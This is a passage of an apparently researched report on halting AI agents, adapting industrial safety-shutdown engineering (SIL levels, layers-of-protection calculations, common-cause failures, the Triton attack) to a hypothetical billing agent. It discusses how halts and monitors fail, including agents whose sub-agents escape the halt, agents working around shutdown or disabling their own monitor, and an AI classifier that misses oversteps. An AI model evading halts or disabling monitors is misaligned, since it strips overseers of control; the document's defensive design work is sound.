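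Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a system that could apply measures like these automatically. One component can decide to pause an action, send it to a person, change its details, defer it, reduce the agent's permissions or roll back a completed step. Controls on the network, the agent's identity, the machine and the data then enforce the decision. The action runs only if every relevant control allows it, so a failed control blocks it. Tallam built the deciding component and found that it answered within a few millionths of a second, but did not test the whole system with a live agent. Any delay in halting an agent is more likely to come from the controls, which may take much longer to respond.

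### Halting the billing agent and checking that it has stopped

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities when a high-risk system presents a risk. None of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has ceased to run, as Perez points out. The billing company has to build that check into its own procedure. For the halt at customer 413, the procedure might be:

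1. Revoke the agent's credentials at the payment company, both billing systems and the mail service. This comes first so that any copy or sub-agent the later steps miss can't charge anyone.
2. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled starts for the agent program.
3. Isolate the agent's server and copy its logs. Then kill the agent program and every script and sub-agent that it started, including those on other servers.
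4. Block the agent's access to the model, at a gateway or by revoking its model key.
5. Cancel the agent's waiting jobs, such as scheduled emails, in each system that holds them.
6. Ask the payment company what happened to any charge that it had received but not answered.

Revoking the credentials immediately leaves customer 413 in both billing systems, and staff will have to sort that out afterwards.

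The company then checks each component without relying on the agent's own reports. The servers' process lists should show no agent programs, scripts or sub-agents. The gateway or model provider should show no new requests under the agent's key, and the queues should hold none of its jobs.

These checks can miss a copy that nobody knows about, so the company also counts the changes made with the agent's credentials. The new billing system should show 413 new records, the payment company 413 charges, the old system 412 deletions and the mail service 412 emails. Staff write down the totals, wait, and count again. The wait has to be longer than the longest delay before any component retries or restarts. If a supervisor program restarts failed programs after ten minutes, a second count after five minutes could miss a copy that has yet to restart.

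If the second count shows 414 charges, staff should check when the payment company received the extra request. If it arrived before the revocation, the company was still processing a request it had already accepted. If it arrived afterwards, one of the agent's credentials still works and something is using it.

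## How safety instrumented systems shut down industrial plants

The billing company has a procedure for halting its agent but doesn't know how often it would work. Refinery engineers have to estimate this for every automatic shutdown they install, and they use the estimate to decide what equipment to buy and how often to test it.

### From sensor to shutdown valve

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, hot oil keeps the temperature at 150°C, and the reaction runs out of control above 190°C. The plant's ordinary control system adjusts the flow of oil, but its valve sticks open and the temperature climbs. At 160°C an alarm sounds, and an operator can close another valve by hand. At 170°C the safety instrumented system cuts off the oil automatically. If that fails too, a mechanical relief valve opens to release the pressure. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a set of slides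 for engineers, shows these protections in the same order.

The automatic shutdown starts with a temperature sensor, separate from the one the control system uses. The shutdown sensor sends its readings to a logic solver, a dedicated computer that compares them with limits. When a reading passes 170°C, the logic solver cuts the current to a valve in the oil line and a spring pushes the valve shut, early enough to keep the reactor below 190°C. Without hot oil, the reactor cools to a safe state. Engineers call this chain a safety instrumented function, and one safety instrumented system can contain many of them.

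Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern safety instrumented systems. IEC 61508 covers safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to plants that process oil, gas and chemicals. Both start with the hazards. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature were too high or too low. For each dangerous scenario, the team estimates how often it would occur and how bad it would be, then compares that risk with the level the company will tolerate.

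According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, the order of priority in IEC 61508 is a safer design, then protective devices such as shutdown functions, then information for users. The billing company could apply the same order by having the payment company refuse any charge above the balance on the old record. The agent then couldn't overcharge anyone, and the billing company would need to halt it less often.

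Suppose the reactor's oil valve sticks open once in ten years and the operator misses one alarm in ten. Without an automatic shutdown, the reaction would run away about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates one runaway in 20,000 years, the shutdown can fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. The engineers write this target into a specification, along with the hazard, the limit that triggers the shutdown, the action it takes, the safe state and the time allowed.

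The law reinforces these standards by requiring plant operators to identify and maintain their safety systems and to show, in a hazard analysis or safety report, that the protections are adequate, according to Perez. Such rules tend to follow disasters. Europe's first directive on major industrial hazards, for example, came after the 1976 toxic release at Seveso, Italy.

### Integrity levels and hidden faults

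IEC 61508 groups these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The reactor's target of 0.005 falls in SIL 2. To claim that level, the engineers also have to meet rules on spare equipment and on how carefully the manufacturers developed each device.

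The probability that a safety function fails when needed depends heavily on testing. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it seizes, nobody may notice until the plant needs it to close. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance of such a hidden fault grows until someone finds and repairs it. Plants therefore carry out proof tests, which run the safety function to reveal faults that its built-in diagnostics miss.

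The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the average probability of failure from this pattern. Let λ be the number of dangerous hidden faults per year and *T* the number of years between tests. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the function has failed is about λ*t*, as long as this number is small. It rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next. The average is the area under that line divided by its length:

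average probability of failure on demand = (1/*T*) × (λ*T*²/2) = λ*T*/2

A hidden fault goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. The results below assume 0.01 dangerous hidden faults per year, or one every 100 years.

| Test interval | Average probability of failure | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.00125 | SIL 2 |
| One year | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| Four years | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

Yearly tests are just enough to meet the reactor's target. To reach the SIL 3 band without any other change, the plant would have to test about every ten weeks.

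These figures are less precise than they look. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates of similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction, so the yearly figure could be from about 0.0017 to 0.015.

Tests also miss some faults. HSE points out that some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, can't be tested without destroying them, and others can't be tested normally while the plant is running. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a class of faults that only a real demand reveals. Suppose a tenth of the reactor's hidden faults escape the yearly test and remain until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years. The average becomes (0.009 × 1)/2 + (0.001 × 10)/2 = 0.0095, almost double the original figure, and the missed faults account for more than half of it.

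### A layers-of-protection calculation for an agent

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, estimates how often a hazard gets past all of its protections. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes it as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and considers one cause and one consequence at a time. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the formula as the frequency of the initial event multiplied by each protection's probability of failure.

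This calculation for the billing agent uses invented numbers and assumes the agent makes ten dangerous errors a year. An approval gate checks the agent's requests, staff can halt it by revoking its credentials, and, as a backup, the payment company automatically freezes the account if the charges look abnormal.

| Protection | Probability that it fails | Dangerous errors that remain, per year |
|---|---|---|
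| None | Not applicable | 10 |
| Approval gate | 0.1 | 1 |
| Halt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backup | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The result is 0.005 harmful events a year, or one every 200 years. Layering is attractive because it achieves this rate with three protections that are not especially reliable individually.

The figure for the approval gate is optimistic, though, because the professional testers in Anthropic's study let through about 86% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the result is 10 × 0.864 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.043 harmful events a year, or one every 23 years. Plant engineers are also wary of protections that rely on people. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that plants rely on an operator to answer need more administration and documentation than ordinary alarms.

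Jahanian stresses that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the protections are independent of one another and of whatever caused the error. If the halt and the backup both depended on blocking the same payment key, and the agent had another, they would fail together. The backup would then add nothing, and the harm would occur once in ten years instead of once in 200. US Department of Energy guidance, DOE (2015), lets engineers count a plant's ordinary control system as only one layer, however many shutdown loops are involved. By the same reasoning, three checks inside the agent program should probably count as one.

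Testing schedules can also make otherwise independent protections more likely to fail together. If staff test two identical devices on the same day, both are most likely to have a hidden fault at the same time, just before the next test. The 61508 Association calculates the average chance that both have failed as λ²*T*²/3, where λ is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. This is a third higher than the λ²*T*²/4 given by multiplying their separate averages. Testing the devices at different times avoids this increase.

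The right measure of reliability also depends on how often a protection has to act. IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand for functions that face no more than one demand a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those that face more. In the example, the halt faces one demand a year and the backup one every ten years, but the approval gate faces ten. For equipment, the two measures can give very different results. If a device develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and faces ten demands a year, the first missed demand would reveal the fault. If staff repaired it at once, they would see about one failure in 100 years. With yearly tests, the device's probability of failure on demand is 0.005, and multiplying that by ten demands a year would wrongly predict one failure every 20 years. A human reviewer differs from such a device because a missed request may go unnoticed and the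 next one may be missed as well.

LOPA also assumes that a protection either works or fails, but a halt often only limits the harm, as the one at customer 413 did. Jahanian studied functions like this, which reduce the severity of an accident already under way, and suggested setting a threshold that separates success from failure. The billing company might count a halt as successful only if it came before the fiftieth overcharge.

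Jahanian works through the example of a fire in a road tunnel, using realistic but altered figures. Ten subsystems, including heat detectors, fans and the tunnel operator, support five functions, and several functions share subsystems. Jahanian calculates the probability of each of the 1,024 combinations of working and failed subsystems, then assigns an outcome to each. If automatic smoke extraction has a failure probability of 0.1, the expected rate of catastrophic fires is 0.024 a year, above the tolerable rate of 0.001. Reducing the failure probability to 0.004 makes the risk tolerable.

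The same method would suit an agent whose approval gate, halt and backup all rely on one login service, because it doesn't require the protections to be independent. The company would have to list the shared parts and work out how many customers each combination of failures would harm.

### Writing down what should trigger a halt

A written shutdown function for the billing agent might read: "If the payment company's records show a charge above the customer's old balance, the payment company rejects the agent's key. The function may fail at most one time in ten, and staff test it every month." That is much easier to test than a general requirement that humans be able to stop the agent.

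*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works towards requirements like this for advanced AI. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which maps a system as a hierarchy of controllers to find control actions that could lead to harm. One resulting rule is that when a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can handle, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. To turn this into a shutdown function, engineers would still need a way to measure the mismatch and a limit at which to act.

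*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring the rate of unsafe actions, whether an agent asks for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it, among other measurements. These could be used as evidence for a safety analysis, though the framework is not a safety standard.

Chemical engineers have an advantage because they know most of the readings that matter. A reactor can't use its oil valve in a new way. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can create new sequences of actions and change tactics as they work. A rule about charges above the old balance would miss an agent that charged the right amount to the wrong customer. The company can add a rule for that case once somebody thinks of it, but its list of rules will never be complete.

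### Shutting down when the signal is lost

The reactor's valve needs electric current to stay open. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the current stops and the spring closes the valve. This arrangement is usual in industry, although Perez notes that IEC 61511 does not require it.

The equivalent for an AI agent is a permission that expires unless renewed. The payment company could give the agent a key that lasts five minutes. A separate program would compare the latest charges with the old balances and renew the key only if they matched. If that program crashed or lost its connection, the key would expire within five minutes and the agent could no longer charge anyone. At two customers a minute, the agent could make at most about ten more charges before then. This method also works with services that check a key's expiry date but not whether it has been revoked.

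The agent must not be able to renew its own key, and the checking program must check what the agent has done before renewing it. If the program renewed the key every few minutes without checking, the key would still expire if the program crashed, but not if the agent was overcharging.

This design also causes more unnecessary halts. If the checking program is unavailable 0.1% of the time, every agent that depends on it stops for nearly nine hours a year. The key may also expire between a charge and a deletion, leaving a customer in both billing systems.

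### Testing the halt

A procedure for halting an agent can stop working without anyone noticing, just as a shutdown valve can seize up. For example, a colleague may give the agent a second payment key, or move some of its sub-agents to a server that the procedure doesn't cover. These faults come from changes rather than wear, so the company should test the procedure after each major change as well as on a fixed schedule.

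If such changes break the procedure at a steady rate, the plant formula still gives a rough answer. Suppose this happens twice a year. With monthly tests, the chance that the halt is broken when needed averages 2 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.08, slightly better than the 0.1 in the invented calculation. With yearly tests it would be broken more than half the time. (The simple formula gives 1 here, because λ*T* is no longer small. The exact average is 0.57.)

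A useful test would halt an agent that has sub-agents running, charges in progress and emails queued. The company would probably run it on a copy of the billing system, but that can't prove that the real payment company will reject the real key. Plants face the same difficulty with valves they can't close while the process is running. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test "partial" if it finds only some faults, and combines partial tests with less frequent full ones. The company could test its procedure on the copy every week and revoke a real agent's key every few months, between customers.

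### Bypasses with an end date

Plants sometimes have to disable, or bypass, a shutdown function, for example to repair a sensor while production continues. Good practice is to record who approved the bypass, why, when it will end and what will protect the plant in the meantime.

The end date matters because a disabled function fails every time it is needed. If the reactor's shutdown is off for 24 hours a year, that adds 24/8,760, or about 0.003, to its average probability of failure. The total rises from 0.005 to about 0.008, still within SIL 2. If someone forgets to restore the function for a month, the total rises to nearly 0.09, and the plant loses most of the protection the shutdown provides.

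Approval gates are far less reliable. A quarter of Claude Code's sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, the gate would miss a quarter of them, plus any that a reviewer wrongly approved. Clicking "don't ask again" can also turn off the check for one type of command. An agent product could require a name and a reason for each bypass, end it after an hour and block access to live systems during the bypass. Users would find this annoying, but they would be less likely to leave the checks off by accident.

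### Limiting false shutdowns

A faulty sensor can also shut down a plant that was in no danger. This shutdown, called a spurious trip, interrupts production and may tempt operators to bypass the safety function. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, therefore gives a way to calculate both the loss of safety and the loss of production.

Engineers often balance the two by installing several sensors and choosing how many must agree. Suppose each sensor develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 100 years, independently of the others, and the plant tests them all together once a year.

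| Arrangement | Probability that a real danger is missed | Effect on false shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.005 | Every false alarm shuts down the plant |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.00003 | About twice as many |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01 | Very few |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0001 | Few |

With three sensors, one can fail without causing a missed danger or a false shutdown. Real sensors often share faults, so the probability of missing a danger is higher than it would be if they failed independently.

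The billing company could use three monitors in the same way, perhaps one that compares charges with old balances, one that watches the total charged per hour, and an AI model that reads the agent's requests. Three copies of the same AI model would be a poor substitute because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The company should also set a limit on false halts. If it ran 1,000 tasks a day and falsely halted 1% of them, staff would have to sort out ten interrupted tasks every day and would soon want to switch the monitors off.

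### What 300 successful trials show

To show with 95% confidence that its halt fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs at least 299 successful trials in a row. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. There must be enough trials that a halt with a failure probability of 0.01 or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. That requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1.

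| Claimed probability of failure | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 |
| Below 0.05 | 59 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed for the 0.01 claim from 299 to 473.

At two minutes per trial, the company could halt 300 test agents in ten hours. Nobody would shut down a refinery 300 times to test a valve, so plant engineers use databases of failures from many similar devices. Human reviewers are harder to test than software because a reviewer who received 300 planted dangerous requests would soon start looking for them.

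The individual figures in the invented calculation are feasible to test, requiring 29 successful trials each for the approval gate and the halt, and 59 for the backup. The combined claim is that all three fail together for only one error in 2,000. Testing that directly, without assuming independence, would take 5,990 dangerous errors with no harmful result.

All of these numbers assume that the trials resemble real demands. Suppose the company halts 300 agents that are each working alone, and every halt succeeds, but 30% of its real emergencies involve sub-agents on other servers, which the halt procedure doesn't reach. The true probability of failure is then 0.3, and another 3,000 trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Trials with cooperative agents also reveal little about an agent that works around the halt, and Perez considers that behavior the clearest difference between agents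 and plants.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, more broadly criticize safety arguments that rest on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. For a halt procedure, the safety case would include test results along with a record of every credential the agent can use, the reasons for each trigger and a review whenever the model or its tools change.

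### Failures built into the design

The missed sub-agents are a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC defines as a failure that follows deterministically from some cause and that people can eliminate only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or a similar factor. From the first day, the halt procedure failed in every emergency with sub-agents and worked in all others, so wear was not the cause.

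The formula λ*T*/2 applies to random hardware failures, which occur at a roughly constant rate. A valve that works today may seize next week, and more frequent testing limits how long the plant runs without a working valve. Testing a faulty program more often helps only if a test includes the conditions that expose the fault. Running the program on two computers does not help, because both copies have the same fault. Once a programmer corrects the fault, it does not return.

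IEC 61508 addresses these failures mainly by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test the software. According to ISO/IEC, the field concentrated on random hardware failures until programmable systems arrived, then focused on mistakes made during design and development.

Learned behaviour is harder to handle than ordinary software, which developers can compare with a specification. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so if the training data omit an important case, the model may get that case wrong, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. ISO/IEC warns that more training on common cases can make matters worse by steering the model away from rare but dangerous ones. A model that keeps learning after its tests may also drift from the behaviour they covered.

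Language models add some randomness, since the same prompt can produce a safe request once and a dangerous one the next time. Repeated trials can be used to estimate how often this happens for that prompt. But the rate depends on the prompt and on what the model has learned, so it can't be applied to new situations the way a valve's failure rate can. Further training can also change it.

A model can also cause harm when no component has failed. Al-Refai and colleagues point to the car industry's work on hazards that come from limited abilities or gaps in the specification rather than broken components. Everything was running normally when Claude Code's classifier misjudged a user's consent, so a conventional equipment check would have found nothing to repair.

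### How safety standards treat AI

Functional-safety standards have been slow to allow AI. *AI at work* (2021) reports that IEC 61508 describes AI for error correction as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1, the lowest level. In 2024, ISO/IEC found that mature standards did not address AI in safety functions, and that some explicitly forbade it.

TR 5469 does not lift those bans. As a technical report, it offers information and advice rather than binding requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. If a company relied on Claude Code's classifier to prevent injuries, the classifier would be AI inside a safety function. The payment company's spending limit is closer to a conventional function guarding an AI system.

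The report sorts AI used in safety functions into classes, according to how far existing standards can apply to the technology, and into usage levels, according to its effect on the final system. A model based on a well-understood physical relationship may be transparent enough to meet those standards. When no such relationship is known, as is often the case with machine learning, compliance is harder to show, so developers have to identify the properties the system needs and find other evidence that it has them. The report also discusses adding a supervisory function to keep the AI's behaviour within safe limits, roughly as a shutdown layer does for an agent.

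A billing company couldn't claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for the controls that stop its AI agent. The standards define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, which doesn't easily include a wrong credit card charge. The company can still use the same calculations, and the standards would clearly cover an agent that controls a reactor.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, goes further. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance and says the document will consider how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026,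 according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

Part 1 still covers all three uses of AI from TR 5469. For the billing company, the conventional safety function is easier to justify. A rule that rejects the agent's key when a charge exceeds the old balance has a specification, and engineers can check the code against it. An AI monitor might catch the charge to the wrong customer, which the rule would miss, but it would be much harder for the company to show how often the monitor catches such errors.

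## Keeping the shutdown layer independent of the agent

A rule that rejects an overcharging agent's key helps only if whatever caused the overcharging hasn't also disabled the rule. Plant engineers keep the safety system separate from the control system for the same reason. A fault in a shared part can both create a danger and disable the protection against it.

Boudreaux, of the equipment maker Emerson, describes this happening at a refinery heater. A single sensor measured the flow of hydrocarbons through the heater's tubes. The control system used the reading to adjust the flow, and the safety system used it to shut the heater down if the flow fell too low. The sensor's insulation fell off, the thin pipes connecting it to the process froze, and the reading stuck. An operator then lowered the target flow. Because the reading never came down, the control system kept closing the valve until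 the flow stopped. The safety system received the same stuck reading, so it left the heater on. The tubes overheated and there was an explosion.

The billing company could make the same mistake. If the agent and its monitor both read the same out-of-date copy of the old records, the agent would overcharge a customer who had just paid, and the monitor would find that the charge matched the balance in that copy. The monitor needs its own connection to the original records.

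### What IEC 61511 requires

In plant practice, separation covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, including the wiring and the logic solver. Equipment that doesn't go to a safe state when it loses power also needs a backup supply and a way to detect the loss.

The control system also must not be able to reprogram the safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), which reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511, requires that the operator's screen be unable to change the safety software. If the control system has to send information to the safety system, it may write only to specific variables. Staff must normally have a manual control, such as an emergency button, that operates the valves without going through the logic solver. After a shutdown, the process normally stays in its safe state until somebody resets the system.

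The current edition of the standard requires separation only as far as the safety system's integrity depends on it, according to Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994. He calls this "backpedaling". Plants routinely let the control system send bypass and reset commands to the safety system, and engineers have to design these links carefully because an accidental bypass is a dangerous failure.

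The rules are stricter for a device like the heater's sensor, whose failure both starts the trouble and blocks the response. Engineers may share such a device between the controls and the shutdown only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Kenexis argues that the analysis must show that the device's dangerous failures are less frequent than the accident rate the company tolerates. The company with the hypothetical reactor tolerates one runaway in 20,000 years. If one sensor served the controls, the alarm and the shutdown, and failed dangerously once in 100 years, it would fail 200 times as often as that limit allows. Boudreaux and Kenexis point out that the analysis can cost more than a second device.

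The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four degrees of separation between control and safety systems. Air-gapped systems share nothing, and interfaced systems connect the two with a simple data link. Integrated systems have separate controllers on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both. Common systems run control and safety functions in the same controller. Integrated systems are spreading, but common ones are still rare. On this scale, an approval check inside the agent program is a common system, and a monitor elsewhere in the same cloud account is an integrated one.

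The guidance also notes that control systems change far more often than safety systems. The difference is probably greater for agents, whose instructions, tools and models may change every few weeks. If the halt is separate from the agent, the company doesn't have to re-examine all of the halt each time the agent changes.

According to Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, engineers may assume that a control system that doesn't meet IEC 61511 reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. On that basis, the company should assume that the checks inside the agent program, which count as a single layer, fail together at least one time in ten.

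Applied to an agent, the plant rules suggest these criteria for a shutdown layer:

- It takes its evidence from records that the agent program doesn't write.
- The agent has no credential that can change, bypass or reset it.
- It works when the agent program and its server have crashed.
- Staff can carry out the last step by hand, for example by rejecting the key at the payment company, even if the monitor is down.
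- After a halt, the agent stays stopped until a person resets it.

### The beta factor

Duplicating components doesn't guarantee that they are independent. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the example of a controller and its standby in the same chassis, connected by the same circuit board. A fault in that board can disable both.

Engineers allow for such faults with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a device's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. If each device develops λ dangerous hidden faults a year, (1 − β)λ of them are independent and βλ affect both devices. With a test every *T* years, exida gives the average probability that both devices have failed:

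((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

The first term is the chance that each device has failed for its own reasons. The second treats the shared faults as if they belonged to a single device. The results below assume λ*T* is 0.01, which gives a single device an average failure probability of 0.005.

| Shared fraction β | Independent faults | Shared faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.00003 |
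| 5% | 0.00003 | 0.00025 | 0.00028 |
| 10% | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.00053 |
| 20% | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.00102 |

If 10% of each device's faults are shared, the pair is about 16 times more likely to fail than two independent devices, and shared faults account for 95% of the pair's failure probability. A third identical device would hardly help, because the shared faults would disable it too.

Engineers have tended to assume low values of β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. For shutdown valves the figure rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the failure probability of the pair in the example. Some installations had no shared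 failures in certain types of equipment and others had a great many, so an average may be badly wrong for any one plant.

### One login for the gate and the halt

If a company knows which part its protections share, it can include that part in the calculation. The invented figures for the billing agent were ten dangerous errors a year, an approval gate and a halt that each fail one time in ten, and a backup that fails one time in twenty. These gave 0.005 harmful events a year, or one every 200 years.

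Suppose the gate and the halt both depend on the company's login service, which is down 5% of the times they need it. Suppose also that the agent program runs actions without review when it can't reach the gate.

- While the service is up: 10 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00475 harmful events a year.
- While it is down: 10 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.025 harmful events a year.

The total is about 0.03 harmful events a year, or one every 34 years. Testing the gate and the halt separately would give little warning of this, because the failure probability of each rises only from 0.1 to 0.145. Treating the two failures as independent and multiplying 0.145 by 0.145 would lead to a prediction of about 0.01 harmful events a year, a third of the true rate. If the backup also needed the login service, the company could expect a harmful event about every two years.

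Most of the added risk comes from how the agent program behaves during an outage. If it held every action until the gate came back, the outages would add no harmful events and the rate would be 0.00475. The agent would do nothing while the gate was down, which may be acceptable for a billing migration but not for an agent that answers emergency calls.

A shared part is also harmless if its failure stops the agent as well. When the payment company's systems are down, staff can't revoke the agent's key, but the agent can't charge anyone either. A shared part is dangerous when the halt needs it but the agent can run without it. For example, staff need the login service to revoke a key, but the agent doesn't need it because it already has the key.

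### What agents share with their shutdown layers

The billing agent and its shutdown layer could have at least seven things in common.

| Shared part | What can go wrong | How to separate it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent can change the monitor's settings, or revoking the shared key cuts off the monitor too | Give the shutdown layer its own keys, which the agent can't read | More keys to renew and protect |
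| Cloud account | An administrator's mistake deletes the monitor but not the agent's scripts | Use a second account, or a second provider | Another bill, and staff who know both systems |
| Server | The agent uses up the memory and the monitor crashes | Run the monitor on its own machine | Usually small |
| Network | An outage blocks the halt command while the agent can still reach the payment company | Use keys that expire unless renewed, or a second connection | More false halts, or a line that is rarely used |
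| Logs | The agent program fails to record a charge, so the monitor misses it | Read the payment company's own records | Possible delays and access fees |
| Model family | The agent and the monitor misread the same instruction | Use fixed rules, or another developer's model | Time to write rules, or customer data going to another company |
| Engineers | One person's misunderstanding goes into both systems | Have different people write and test the halt | Staff time, which a small company may not have |

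Separate credentials and a separate server are the obvious first steps because they are cheap and prevent the agent from disabling its own monitor. Using different engineers is harder. The 61508 Association warns that when one supplier builds both systems, the same people may design, modify and maintain them. It recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams. A company with three engineers could at least have one who hasn't worked on the agent write the specification for the halt and test the halt.

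### An AI model as the monitor

Engineers disagree about whether an AI model belongs in the shutdown layer. The first edition of IEC 61511, from 2003, says that engineers who choose a programmable logic solver for use at SIL 2 because of its record in earlier use may not choose one that uses artificial intelligence. The rule predates today's language models, but its emphasis on predictable behaviour still applies.

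The main objection to using an AI monitor is that it may share the agent's weaknesses. Models from one family have learned from much the same data, so an ambiguous instruction that leads the agent to refund the wrong customers may also lead the monitor to approve the refunds. Using a monitor from another developer reduces the overlap but probably doesn't remove it, since developers train on many of the same public sources.

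Fixed rules, however, catch only the errors that somebody thought of. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit three rooms. A first check can compare the plan with the request before the robot moves, but only sensor data can reveal that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and only monitoring during the movement can reveal that the robot is going too fast. They propose a separate check for each stage, combining learned models with formal rules.

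Each of these three checks covers a different danger and all three have to work, so none is a backup for another. If each one works 95% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the time. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating such figures for real agents is an unsolved problem.

The same kind of conditional probability shows how much an AI monitor adds to a fixed rule. Suppose the rule misses 10% of dangerous errors and the monitor misses 17%, as Claude Code's classifier did with real oversteps. If the misses are independent, 1.7% of errors get past both. But if the monitor misses 60% of the errors that the rule misses, 6% get past both. The company can estimate this overlap by collecting errors that the rule missed and running the monitor on them.

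Even 6% is better than 10%, provided that the monitor can add halts but can't cancel the rule's. False alarms are the larger problem. The classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, so the billing task's 4,000 changes would trigger about 16 false halts. It would make more sense for the AI monitor to hold doubtful actions for review and for only the rule to trigger an automatic halt.

### The Triton attack

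In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were separate from the plant's ordinary controls, but networks connected them to the rest of the company.

The first sign came in June, when a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. According to E&E News, specialists from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, tested the controller in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped while the engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong. Investigators then found malicious software, later called Triton, in at least six safety controllers. A badly configured firewall had let the attackers into the company's office computers, and from there they reached the safety systems. The plant stayed down for more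 than a week.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed software to disable a refinery's safety systems while everything appeared normal, but that it caused a fault and the safety systems shut the refinery down.

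The August shutdown is good evidence for equipment that stops the plant when it detects a fault in itself, but it does little to show that the separation worked. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* presents the shutdown as a success because the controller detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state. But E&E News's sources believed that the attackers hadn't meant to trip the controllers, and better-written software might have stayed hidden until the plant needed the controllers.

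Two ordinary precautions might have limited the damage. One was to switch controllers out of the mode that accepts new programs, since the attackers could alter only those that staff had left in it. The other was to investigate more suspiciously in June, which might have revealed the attackers two months earlier. An unexplained halt therefore deserves as much attention as a failure to halt. According to Derbyshire, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment of the safety system.

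Unlike the Triton attackers, who had to break in, an agent starts inside the company's network with working credentials. A shutdown layer for the billing agent should therefore refuse all connections from the agent's servers and accept new settings only while an authorised person has enabled changes.

### An agent that can anticipate the halt

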